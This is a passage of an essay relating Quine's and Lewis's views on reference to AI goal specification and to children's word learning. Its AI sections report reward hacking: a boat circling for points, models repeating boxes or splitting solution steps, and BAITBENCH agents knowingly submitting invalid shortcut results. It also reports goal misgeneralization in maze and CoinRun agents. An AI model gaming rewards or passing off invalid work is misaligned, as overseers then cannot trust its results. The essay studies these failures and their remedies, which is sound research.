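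DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to help an agent reach the goal, which changed the best plan because it wasn't potential-based. If the extra reward were instead the change in a potential $\Phi$, such as the boat's distance along the course in metres, then without discounting, moving from 100 to 130 metres would earn 30 points and going back would lose 30, so a full circle would earn nothing. Rewarding each target only once would also stop the circling, but an agent could then hit every target and never cross the finishing line.

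### Too many keys

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

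In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys earned no reward, and fetching them delayed the remaining reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only pictures of the keys it already held.

Langosco and colleagues use an agent's score on its training reward to distinguish learning the wrong goal from having a badly chosen reward. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores highly, as the boat did, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly. They describe their agents' learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but acknowledge that other goals might also explain what the agents did.

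They tested this in another game, CoinRun. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right, they made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An engineer who used the critic to find out the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop there. So before asking what "the goal" of such an agent refers to, we may have to say which part of the agent we mean.

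Coins and walls aren't co-present candidates, and neither are keys and chests. Like wolves and snow, they coincided only in training.

### Repeated boxes and split steps

More recent models have raised their scores by repeating or dividing things. *VLM-R1* (2025) describes training a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, to draw boxes around named objects in photographs. The reward was mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a set of boxes matches the correct ones. The scoring software ignored any category of object that wasn't in the photograph, so wrong boxes in those categories didn't lower the reward. The model learned to list far too many objects, often repeating the same box, and the reward stayed fairly high. On a test that included every category, the model's score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after.

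Language models that solve maths problems have done something similar with the steps of their solutions. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a second model as a grader, which marked each step as correct or incorrect and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the grader accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. The model being trained raised the first term by splitting simple operations into many small steps. For example, a rejected solution with four correct steps and one incorrect step gets 0.32. If the model splits each correct step in two, eight of the nine steps are correct, and the same solution gets about 0.36.

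Another of their rewards gave each correct step in an $n$-step solution $1/n$ of a point. A correct step therefore earned a tenth of a point in a ten-step solution but a whole point in a one-step solution, and the model started to put entire solutions into a single step.

These steps are a bit like undetached rabbit parts. Every solution has at least one step, but the number of steps depends on how someone divides it up. Here the model divided the solution itself, by placing the markers that showed where each step began and ended. The keeper's machine didn't have that kind of control, because it could choose a breed but couldn't change what counted as one rabbit.

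Summing the rewards for steps also causes problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that it made a model produce more thinking steps instead of solving the problem. The paper argues for using the lowest step reward rather than the sum, because adding a step can't raise the minimum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent rewarded for each step on a website may keep filling in fields and never submit the form.

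In all these cases, the units differed enough to change what a system did. But an engineer can find out what earned the points by reading the scoring program and any grader's marks. A reward for steps can be a bad one even when what it rewards is determinate.

A system can also do the wrong thing without having misunderstood the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting the reward. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, and prompts about validity reduced the rate of exploitation by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks used artificial tables and three families of shortcut, so we can't infer from this rate how often agents cheat in ordinary research. But settling what the words in an agent's instructions refer to won't stop it from taking a shortcut that it has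 recognised as invalid.

### Stating the unit

The simplest remedy is to put the right unit into the reward. To discourage surplus boxes, *VLM-R1* multiplied the old reward by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of correct boxes}}{\text{number of boxes drawn}}\right),$$

where the correct boxes are the ones in the annotations. If the picture shows two rabbits and the model draws six boxes, it keeps only a third of the reward. With this change, the trained model scored 21.1 instead of 11.8 on the same test, and 31.01 instead of 21.68 on a harder one.

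The multiplier checks the number of boxes but not whether two of them are on the same rabbit. If the model draws two boxes on one rabbit and none on the other, the multiplier is 1, and only the rest of the reward can reflect the mistake. The reward in *VideoSeg-R1* (2025) includes this check. It pairs each predicted box with at most one true box, and each good enough match adds $1/\max(N, K)$, where $N$ is the number of true boxes and $K$ the number of predicted ones. One box on each rabbit earns 1, but two boxes on one rabbit earn only ½, because the second has no true box left to match.

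For maths solutions, Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that used only the grader's final verdict, so splitting a step earned nothing extra. This reward did better than the one with the 0.4 term, which was the worst of the four they compared. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding extras such as efficiency only when the agent reaches the goal. According to the guide, this can be too strict early on, when every attempt fails and the agent gets no reward to learn from. It also recommends rewarding verified changes in the page's state rather than the actions themselves.

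When several candidate referents are present together, stating which unit to count can separate them if their numbers differ. The keeper can give one point per rabbit, with a rule for when a rabbit is the same one as before. But a program has to apply that rule, and the vision-language models that miscounted a single bench would apply it badly. If the program gave a returning rabbit a new identity number, the machine could gain points by moving one rabbit in and out of view.

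### Adding cases where the goals differ

If a learned goal goes wrong because two things always coincided in training, engineers can add levels in which they don't. Langosco and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level taught an agent to find them anywhere.

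The keys-and-chests game needed a larger share of separating levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. With standard training, agents still overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the levels were separating ones.

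They also show why a small proportion of separating levels may not be enough. Suppose the scores in each level run from 0 to 1, and the separating levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training. An agent with the wrong goal can play perfectly in all the other levels, so the wrong goal lowers its average score by at most $\alpha$. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

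Their remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that chases surplus keys scores poorly in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, so it trains on that level more often. The strongest version of this method worked in all three of their games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals.

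But that version had to know the best possible score in each level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated that maximum from the best score so far, the method did worse than standard training on keys and chests. Agents seldom score highly by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret in those levels was too low.

The method also depends on the reward being reliable in the separating levels. New breeds in training would help a machine learn that the keeper wants rabbits if the reward counts rabbits. But if the reward still gives a point a year for each living rabbit, training on the new breeds will only teach the machine more reliably to produce stages. And no breed could rule out the compensated stage goal, which counts stages rabbit by rabbit.

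### Looking for disagreement, then asking

Adding separating levels is easier if the engineers already know which goals they need to separate. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes a way to look for the alternatives automatically. The method trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must give the right answers on the labelled data, but training also pushes the heads to disagree on a second, unlabelled set. A person then labels a few examples from the second set, and the engineers keep the head that gets them right.

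One head of the wolf classifier might learn to detect wolves and another to detect snow, and the label for one photograph of a wolf on grass could be enough to choose between them. Training several networks separately doesn't solve the problem, because they all tend to learn whichever rule is simplest.

Of three heads trained on the keeper's older breed, one could learn to predict her preferences by counting rabbits, another by counting stages and the third by counting parts. They would disagree about which new breed is best, so asking the keeper one question would be enough to choose among them. This only works if one of the heads has learned the right goal.

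The method can't separate rabbits from rabbit stages for a classifier that reports whether a photograph shows a rabbit. *Diversify and Disambiguate* acknowledges that the heads won't differ when only one function fits the training data, and here the two candidates are the same function.

Concept extrapolation is a related approach. Stuart Armstrong, who works on it at the company Aligned AI, discussed it in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), including whether there is only one way to extrapolate a concept. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the company's agent, ACE, learned to go for the coin after training on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. ACE kept learning in the new levels but received no reward information there. According to Fortune (2023), it formed rival hypotheses about its goal, tested them against what it saw, and needed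 50 examples with the coin in different places before it settled on the coin.

These few examples can't have been what favoured the coin, because a level with the coin in the middle and no reward fits "reach the end" as well as it fits "get the coin". Something else, such as a preference built into the algorithm, must have decided between the two goals. The same would be true of any method that chose rabbits over rabbit stages without asking the keeper or using a reward that counts them differently.

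### Keeping every reward that fits

A machine could also stay uncertain about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward that a designer writes down, the proxy, as evidence about the reward she has in mind. If $\tilde r$ is the proxy and $r^*$ the true reward, the machine calculates

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a designer who wants $r^*$ would write $\tilde r$. It is high if a machine that follows $\tilde r$ in the training environment scores well on $r^*$. The method therefore keeps as a candidate every reward that would have made $\tilde r$ a sensible choice, and the machine plans to avoid states where those rewards differ widely.

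The feed example shows a possible downside of this caution. With 1,200 units of feed, the older breed gave the keeper 150 rabbits, 600 stages and 300 parts. The proxy fitted all three goals equally well, so suppose the machine assigns equal probability to each being the intended one. The table gives every breed's results as multiples of the older breed's.

| Breed | Rabbits | Stages | Parts | Worst case | Average |
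|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short-lived | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Long-lived | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A machine that plans for the worst case keeps the older breed, because mixing in any of the others would make the worst case worse. The keeper then gets half the rabbits she could have had. A machine that plans for the average raises short-lived rabbits. This happens to be what she wants, but if she had wanted stages, she would have got half as many as she could have had. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) plans with the average and acknowledges that this ignores the uncertainty.

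The machine does better if it can ask. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in experiments, and describes systems that ask the user about the states they are most unsure of. In *Simplifying Reward Design*, the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them all as evidence. If the keeper wrote one reward for the older breed and another for a farm with all four breeds, the machine could learn from the second that she wants rabbits.

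But inverse reward design wouldn't have helped with the boat. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in training. The boat agent was already driving in circles in the game it trained on, so under this assumption the score would have been evidence that the engineers wanted a boat to drive in circles.

An agent using the method can consider both the rabbit goal and the stage goal, and be careful when the best breed differs between them. The method can't determine whether the goal is rabbits or compensated stages, but it doesn't need to, because the same breed is best for both.

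## Does naturalness favour rabbits over stages and parts?

Something other than the examples must have decided between ACE's possible goals. The philosopher David Lewis thought that every word faces a similar problem, because many interpretations fit whatever its users say and do. He looked for the deciding factor in the things a word might refer to. Some groups of things share a real similarity, as bits of gold do, and others are arbitrary. The naturalness of a property or kind is the degree to which it marks a real similarity. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis proposed that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances fit with its use against the naturalness of its referents. This view later became known as reference magnetism.

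If rabbits are more natural than rabbit-stages, Quine was wrong to think that there is no fact about which of them "gavagai" refers to. The linguist wouldn't need more evidence from the speaker, because rabbits' greater naturalness would make them the referent.

### Why fit isn't enough

A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name then refers to the person who best fits the detective's theory, as long as words like "murder" already refer. Lewis asked what would happen if all our words got their reference this way at once. Any assignment of referents that made our theory true would then be as good as any other. If the theory was consistent, there would always be such an assignment as long as the world contained enough things, so the theory could be false only by being wrong about how many things there are. Lewis found this incredible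 and concluded that something besides the truth of our theory must constrain reference.

He thought naturalness came in degrees. The most natural properties are those that physicists are trying to list in a fundamental theory, such as mass and charge. The silver things are a more natural group than the metal things, and the metal things are more natural than the green things. "Grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue after it, are even less natural. But a word can still have an unnatural referent if its use clearly requires one. "Grue" refers to grue things because philosophers defined it that way.

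### Measuring naturalness by length

Lewis's measure is the length of the definition that connects a property to the perfectly natural ones. Definitions of cats and puddles would be very long, but definitions of arbitrary collections would be far longer. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, spells this out. Let $L(p)$ be the length of the shortest definition of $p$ in perfectly natural terms, and let an interpretation $I$ assign the referent $I(w)$ to each word $w$. Then the interpretation's total length is

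$$\sum_{w} L(I(w)),$$

and among interpretations that fit equally well, the one with the smallest total wins. When fit and naturalness conflict, Lewis left the rate of exchange between them vague, and accepted that this would leave some reference indeterminate.

The definitions have to start from perfectly natural properties, because any property has a short definition in a suitably chosen vocabulary. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", paired it with "bleen", which means blue before the date and green after it. For someone who starts with those two words, "grue" needs no definition, while "green" has to be defined as "grue before the date and bleen after it". Lewis had met the same difficulty in his theory of laws of nature, where a scientist could replace an entire physical theory with the sentence "everything is F", with "F" true of all and only the things in worlds where that theory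 holds.

With the starting point fixed, the measure works well against proxy functions, which reassign every word's referent and adjust the rest of the language to match. Suppose the definition of "asleep" takes $n$ symbols. If "asleep" is instead true of anything that is the cosmos minus one sleeping thing, the obvious definition uses the same $n$ symbols and adds "the cosmos minus". Williams explains that the strange interpretation's definitions are longer because they are built by adding to the ordinary ones.

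Lewis also judged individual things by their boundaries. He compared a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at Bruce's surface but hardly change at the chunk's edge. This difference counts against the chunk but not against the cosmos minus Bruce, whose inner boundary is Bruce's own surface. To reject that candidate, Lewis would have to rely on the longer definition, or on his remark that Bruce is also more of a centre of causal activity than the chunk.

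Williams notes that none of this guarantees that ordinary interpretations are simpler than strange ones. A strange referent might have a shorter definition that nobody has found, or a symmetry might make two interpretations equally simple. The complex numbers have such a symmetry, since swapping $i$ and $-i$ throughout leaves every truth of arithmetic true. Williams suggests that we could accept a little indeterminacy in cases like that.

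### Rabbits and their stages

Lewis didn't expect naturalness to count much against Quine's original alternatives to rabbits. In a footnote to *Putnam's Paradox*, he wrote that rabbit-stages, undetached rabbit parts and the fusion of all rabbits seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". He didn't explain why, but applying his measure to each candidate suggests a reason.

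"Stage of a rabbit" looks longer than "rabbit" because it contains the word. In *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001), Theodore Sider defines a thing's stage at a moment as a part of it that exists only at that moment and overlaps every part the thing has then. Anyone who can define "rabbit" needs to add only this short definition to define "rabbit-stage".

But the definition can also go the other way. Many philosophers, including Lewis and Sider, think a thing persists by having different temporal parts at different times, much as a road has different parts in different places. They could define a rabbit-stage first, as a brief thing with a certain physical arrangement, and then define a rabbit as a series of such stages connected in the right way.

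The table uses invented lengths to compare the two starting points. If whole rabbits come first, "rabbit" takes 40 symbols and "stage of" takes 5. If stages come first, "rabbit-stage" takes 40, the connection between stages of one continuing thing takes 10, and joining them into a whole takes another 5. Identity counts as one symbol. The totals include "same" because a translator who interprets "gavagai" as true of stages also has to change what "same" means.

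| Starting point | "Gavagai" is true of rabbits | "Gavagai" is true of stages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rabbits | 40 + 1 = 41 | 45 + 11 = 56 |
| Stages | 55 + 1 = 56 | 40 + 10 = 50 |

The rabbit interpretation is shorter from the first starting point and the stage interpretation is shorter from the second, just as "green" and "grue" are each simpler in their own vocabulary. Adding other nouns, such as "river" and "hut", doesn't remove this dependence on the starting point. If ten nouns all have the lengths given for "rabbit" in the table, the whole-thing interpretation is shorter by 60 symbols in the first row, and the stage interpretation is shorter by 141 in the second.

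Which row is right depends on what the perfectly natural properties belong to. If they belong to particles that last through time and have no temporal parts, definitions will start with lasting things and build lasting rabbits out of them. Lewis was inclined to think they belong to points or point-sized things that each exist for only an instant. On that view, anything larger or longer-lasting has to be constructed from these, and a rabbit stage requires less construction than a rabbit. So his metaphysics seems to favour stages, although he never drew that conclusion.

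The advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. If being a rabbit depends partly on ancestry, as many biologists and philosophers think, then a momentary, accidental copy of a rabbit wouldn't be a rabbit-stage. The definition of "rabbit-stage" would have to mention connections to earlier stages, including those of the rabbit's parents. It would then contain much of what the definition of "rabbit" needs, and would mainly lack the final step of joining the stages together.

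However, Lewis thought that a property gains some naturalness if it belongs only to things with clear boundaries, which would favour "rabbit" over "rabbit-stage". Nothing in a sleeping rabbit changes when a one-minute stage of it begins or ends, so the stage's limits in time are rather like the limits in space of the chunk of matter behind Bruce. The rabbit's life has more definite limits. Its heart stops when it dies, though its death is a less sharp boundary than its surface, since it weighs the same just afterwards as it did before. Lewis didn't say how to weigh clear boundaries against a longer definition.

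### Parts, the fusion and rabbithood

Naturalness counts more clearly against undetached rabbit parts than against stages. A severed foot might be just like an attached one for a moment, so a definition of "undetached rabbit part" has to mention the rest of the animal. Suppose someone starts with cells and defines a rabbit, roughly, as a connected mass of living rabbit cells that isn't part of a larger one. Defining an undetached part as any portion of such a mass then takes a few more symbols. Starting from stages reversed the order of definition, but starting from something smaller than a rabbit doesn't, because the whole rabbit still has to be defined before its undetached parts.

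Most of these parts also have poor boundaries. An ear or a liver is fairly distinct from what surrounds it, but the front 40% of a rabbit ends in the middle of the animal's tissues. The sentence "nothing is both a rabbit and an ear" already counted against undetached parts, so both fit and naturalness count against them.

The fusion of all rabbits is harder to rank. Defining it as the sum of every rabbit takes one more step than defining "rabbit". But someone could perhaps define it directly as all the living rabbit tissue there ever is, without saying where one rabbit stops and the next begins, and that definition might be shorter. Rabbithood, the property all rabbits share, takes exactly as long to define as "rabbit", because both definitions specify the same property. The interpretation on which "gavagai" names rabbithood is still longer, because "there is" has to become something like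 "there is an instance of" in the rest of the language.

That makes the logical words important. In the simplest statement of his proposal, Lewis supposed that the interpretation of the logical vocabulary "somehow takes care of itself". Quine's translator doesn't grant this, since he reinterprets "same" along with "gavagai". In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider extends naturalness to words of every kind, including "there is" and "and", and treats naturalness as a basic, undefined notion. On this view, identity could be a more natural meaning for "same" than "stages of one rabbit", whatever the nouns refer to.

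In *Comments on Ted Sider's "Which questions are substantive?"* (2007), Williams asked Sider how this basic notion works and why it should apply to parts of sentences instead of whole ones. A sentence about rabbits and its compensated counterpart about stages are true in exactly the same circumstances, so naturalness couldn't favour either reading if it belonged only to the circumstances that whole sentences describe.

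Sider accepts reference magnetism, but he thinks that ordinary nouns are true of stages, as in his treatment of the statue and the lump of clay. So someone can accept that naturalness helps to settle reference without concluding that "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits.

### The charge that naturalness is just more theory

Putnam complained that causal theories are "just more theory" for him to reinterpret, and the same complaint would apply to naturalness. Lewis gave the same reply in both cases. The referents themselves have to be natural, and it is not enough for an interpretation to make a theory about naturalness true.

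Lewis thought the charge was tempting for two reasons. One is that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. Whenever someone describes a constraint, the sceptic can ask how the words in the description got their reference, and no answer will satisfy him. But the description could still be correct, and its words could refer determinately because of the constraint it describes.

The other reason is the assumption that people decide how their words refer. If a constraint held only because we adopted it, adopting it would be one more thing we said or thought, and Putnam could reinterpret that too. Lewis concluded that what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even what settles it.

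Michael Devitt had given much the same reply about causation, but he came to think that it left something out. In *On Determining Reference* (1997), he considers a relation he calls reference*, which connects the name of his cat Nana to a neighbour's dog, Fido, and "cat" to dogs. He argues that we need to know why reference matters more than reference*, not just that the two differ. He answers that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman who thinks "I love that cat" strokes Nana, and a thought about dogs wouldn't explain why.

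A defender of naturalness needs a similar explanation. Devitt's answer rules out dogs as what "Nana" names, but anyone who strokes Nana also strokes a stage of her, and he admits that it remains an open question why "Nana" doesn't name a temporal part of the cat. Lewis would say that having natural referents is part of what it is for an interpretation to be correct, so no further explanation is needed. This position is consistent, but it gives a reader who doubts the naturalness constraint little reason to accept it.

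Putnam also called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physics already relies on such talk. When physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, they discovered a real difference between them, not merely that different neutrinos belong to different classes, as any two things do.

### When numbers are simpler than rabbits

Williams's main objection uses strange interpretations that aren't defined in terms of the ordinary one. It relies on Leon Henkin's theorem that every consistent theory in a standard logical language is true on some interpretation. Henkin also showed how to construct such an interpretation, and its objects can be almost anything, including numbers.

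Williams gives the example of a theory with only two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". The recipe adds a name for an example of each, say "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the non-dog. Now let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1, and let "dog" be true of 0 only. Both sentences are then true, and "dog" has a far shorter definition than any biology or physics could give it.

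The recipe for an arithmetical interpretation of everything people ordinarily believe would be much longer. But its length depends on the theory, while the length of an ordinary definition of "rabbit" depends on how many layers of physics separate rabbits from particles. In a world with enough layers, the ordinary definition would be longer than the recipe, and the arithmetical interpretation would come out best. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, describes Williams's argument as raising the possibility of such "Pythagorean worlds", which otherwise resemble ours. Their inhabitants would say "there's a rabbit" when they saw one, but they would be talking about arithmetic.

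Requiring a causal connection would rule this out, since numbers don't cause anyone to say anything. Lewis preferred not to require one, because he thought causes matter to reference only when they are part of what speakers believe about the thing they are naming. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2011), Williams discusses three other repairs. One, which he calls macronaturalism, allows some large-scale properties to be natural in their own right, however long their definitions in terms of physics would be.

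If being a rabbit is such a property, then naturalness favours rabbits over stages and parts as easily as it favours them over numbers. But a philosopher who claims that it is has to explain why being a rabbit has this status and being a rabbit-stage doesn't. An obvious reason is that biologists explain things by appealing to rabbits. The appeal to super-explanatory properties relied on the same idea and had the same weakness, since whatever we explain by the presence of a rabbit we could also explain by the presence of its stages.

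### Whether Lewis held the view

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed reference magnetism, and that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons against it. In an earlier draft, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006), Schwarz allowed naturalness a limited role in Lewis's theory but thought that Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, by contrast, treats the greater eligibility of some properties as an essential part of Lewis's account of how we refer to them.

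*Putnam's Paradox* gives Schwarz some support. Lewis says there that he is following Putnam in starting with language, and that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires. In *New Work*, he starts with them. He represents a person's beliefs by a function $C$, which gives each possible world a probability, and her desires by a function $V$, which gives each world a score. The two functions fit the person if she always chooses the option with the highest expected score.

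Many perverse pairs of functions fit equally well. Suppose a rabbit keeper sees and does the same things in two possible worlds, but the rabbits she never sees are thriving in one and suffering in the other. If we swap the probabilities and scores of these worlds, every action looks as good to her as before, but she now counts as preferring that the unseen rabbits suffer. Lewis rules out such interpretations by a principle of charity, which favours attributing beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with her life. He thinks we can't apply this principle without distinguishing natural properties from unnatural ones.

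This is a sensible way to interpret people and could help with machines, but it doesn't favour rabbits over compensated stages. A desire for as many rabbits as possible scores each world exactly as a desire for as many stages as possible does, if the stages are counted rabbit by rabbit. The two desires are therefore a single function $V$, so naturalness can't favour one over the other. The question arises only when we ask what the individual words in a description of that desire refer to.

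Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride defend the usual reading of Lewis on this point. *Lewis on magnetism*, a reply to them, reports their view that his earlier work explained only how sentences get their truth conditions, and that magnetism explains how single words get their reference. It objects that magnetism gives sensible results only for languages that can express a great deal, and only if the meanings of the logical words stay fixed. The second condition fails for rabbits and stages, because Quine's translator won't keep the meaning of "same" fixed.

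### How much depends on the speaker

David Chalmers accepts that naturalness plays a part in reference, but in *Twentieth Excursus* he argues that it does so mostly through speakers' own beliefs. "Gold" refers to an element and not to a mixed kind that includes fool's gold. People who know the facts about both also judge that fool's gold isn't gold, which suggests they were using the word for a natural kind all along. We expect "mass" to pick out something natural, "weight" less so, and "Canberra" hardly at all.

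Chalmers contrasts this weak form of magnetism with an ultra-strong form, on which naturalness can override the judgments of informed and reflective speakers. On that view, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the area on our maps, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this. The evidence for magnetism comes from speakers' judgments about cases, so it can hardly support a theory that lets naturalness override them.

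If we apply his test to "rabbit", most people would say that a rabbit lives for years and so isn't a momentary stage. But Sider, who has thought about the matter longer than most people, judges that the word is true of stages. A Quinean would add that a translator can reinterpret the judgment too.

A defender of Lewis could retreat to the claim that naturalness only breaks ties, as it does in Lewis's treatment of addition. Saul Kripke imagined "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. A pupil who has only added small numbers has done nothing that distinguishes the two. Lewis thinks the pupil means addition by default, because quaddition is less natural, though the pupil could mean quaddition by deciding to.

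Naturalness only has to break a tie between rabbits and compensated stages, because the two fit use exactly equally well. But it's hard to find evidence that it does so. Suppose a club resolves to use "rabbit" for all rabbits except those born on a Monday. Its word will then refer to only the rabbits not born on a Monday, however unnatural that group is. If even a small difference in use always outweighs a large difference in naturalness, then no ordinary case shows that naturalness affects reference, and we have to assume without such evidence that it does where use can't settle the matter. Chalmers does allow it a limited role of this sort, where speakers' judgments are irrational or missing.

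His weak form of magnetism does almost nothing to fix what an image classifier's labels refer to, because the classifier has no belief that dogs form a natural kind and makes no reflective judgments about cases. If naturalness settles what the label "dog" refers to, it must do so from outside the classifier, as Lewis proposed.

### What could be natural for a machine?

On Lewis's view, naturalness doesn't depend on our interests and is the same for every machine and every person. An engineer who wanted to know whether a network's concept was about rabbits or rabbit-stages would therefore have to find out whether whole things or stages are more fundamental. Testing the network or reading its weights would not help answer that question.

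Suppose instead that the designers' interests made some properties more natural than others. One farm sells rabbits, so its owners count rabbits. Another rents them out by the year, so its owners count rabbit-years, which are one-year stages of rabbits. If both farms installed the same network, its concept would be about rabbits on the first farm and stages on the second. Someone who thinks labels get their reference from their users could accept this. But the designers' purposes would then determine what the concept refers to, and calling those purposes a kind of naturalness would add nothing to the explanation.

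Quine offered a third possibility in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He argued that nobody could learn a word from examples without already finding some things more similar than others. A child who has heard several yellow things called "yellow" has to apply the word to new cases, and the examples alone don't determine which ones count. So some standard of similarity must be innate. Quine thought natural selection explained why ours works as well as it does, since animals whose expectations usually failed would tend to die before reproducing. Science later improves on this standard. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo.

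A trained network has its own standard of similarity. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the closer two lists are, the more alike it treats the photographs. This standard can explain why a classifier extends a label from wolves in snow to empty snow, or to wolves on grass. It doesn't determine whether a label applies to rabbits or to their stages, because a photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of its current stage and has only one list of numbers.

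We could also measure the length of a definition from the machine's own variables instead of from physics. This would resemble another of Williams's repairs, "parochial eligibility", which replaces the single starting point in physics with a more local one. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) explores versions of Lewis's theories, including his account of reference, that don't use perfectly natural properties.

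SAM 3, which outlines and follows things in videos, shows how this might work. Specifying a frame-long stage takes one of its detector's masks, while specifying a lasting rabbit takes a long series of linked masks. Specifying the rabbit takes only one of its tracker's identity numbers, while specifying a stage takes that number and a frame. So the detector's variables favour stages and the tracker's favour rabbits, as in the two rows of the table, but here an engineer can see which variables each component has.

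That still doesn't settle reference, because it assumes that a mask stands for a stage and not for a lasting rabbit that the camera has captured at one moment. Lewis could start from mass and charge because he took them to be features of the world, whatever anyone's words referred to. But a machine's masks and identity numbers are representations, and the original question was what they refer to.

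## Do machines come to divide the world into the same units as people?

A child who hears "rabbit" has much the same evidence as Quine's linguist, yet almost every child ends up counting rabbits as the adults around her do. Quine thought children learned this from language. On his account, a young child uses "mama", "water" and "apple" alike, for recurring bits of experience. She learns to tell one apple from two, or from more apple, only when she learns plurals, numerals and words like "another".

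### How toddlers extend a new word

Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this account on two-year-olds, who were only beginning to use that grammar. An experimenter showed each child an unfamiliar object, such as a copper plumbing fitting, and called it a "blicket". The child then had to pick the blicket from two new displays, a plastic fitting of the same shape and a few pieces of copper. On other trials the experimenter named an unfamiliar substance, such as a hair gel, and the child chose between the same gel in a different number of piles and another substance in the gel's original arrangement.

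Children might base their choices on whatever looks most striking. To test this, one experiment used objects with plain shapes, such as pyramids, and put most of the substances into elaborate shapes. The table shows how often children chose the display that matched the original in shape and number. Guessing would give 50%.

| Age | Objects | Substances |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 32% |
| 2½ | 91% | 16% |

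The children extended words for objects by shape and number, and words for substances by material. The two-year-olds did no better when they heard "a blicket" or "some stad" than when they heard "my blicket" and "my stad". Those who already used "a" and plurals correctly did no better than the others, though at two and a half there was a small correlation between using them correctly and doing well on the task.

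Toddlers' preference for whole objects is too weak to explain the 89%. When Soja and colleagues asked twelve other children which display they would like to play with, the children chose the whole object 65% of the time. In an earlier study by Soja, the alternative was an intact object of the same material but another shape, and children of two and a half chose the matching shape only 73% of the time. Toddlers seem to have rejected the copper pieces so often because they didn't think pieces could be a blicket at all.

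Even younger children prefer whole objects to parts. An abstract by George Hollich, Roberta Golinkoff and Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, released by Purdue News Service, describes teaching 12- and 19-month-olds a word for an object made of two parts. Either part could have been a separate object, and one was especially eye-catching. When the children heard the word again, they looked longer at the whole object than at either part. Bloom and Kelemen (1995) describe a common explanation, that people start learning words with a "whole object assumption". But children can override this assumption and take a new word to name an action if an adult visibly prepares for the action before saying the word.

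These experiments are good evidence against Quine's account of how children learn, but they don't count against his argument about reference. The copper pieces were detached, so a child whose "blicket" was true of undetached parts of such fittings would also have rejected them and chosen the plastic fitting, which has undetached parts. A child whose word was true of stages of such fittings would have made the same choice. The experiments do show that the children grouped things into wholes before they had the words that Quine's translator reinterprets.

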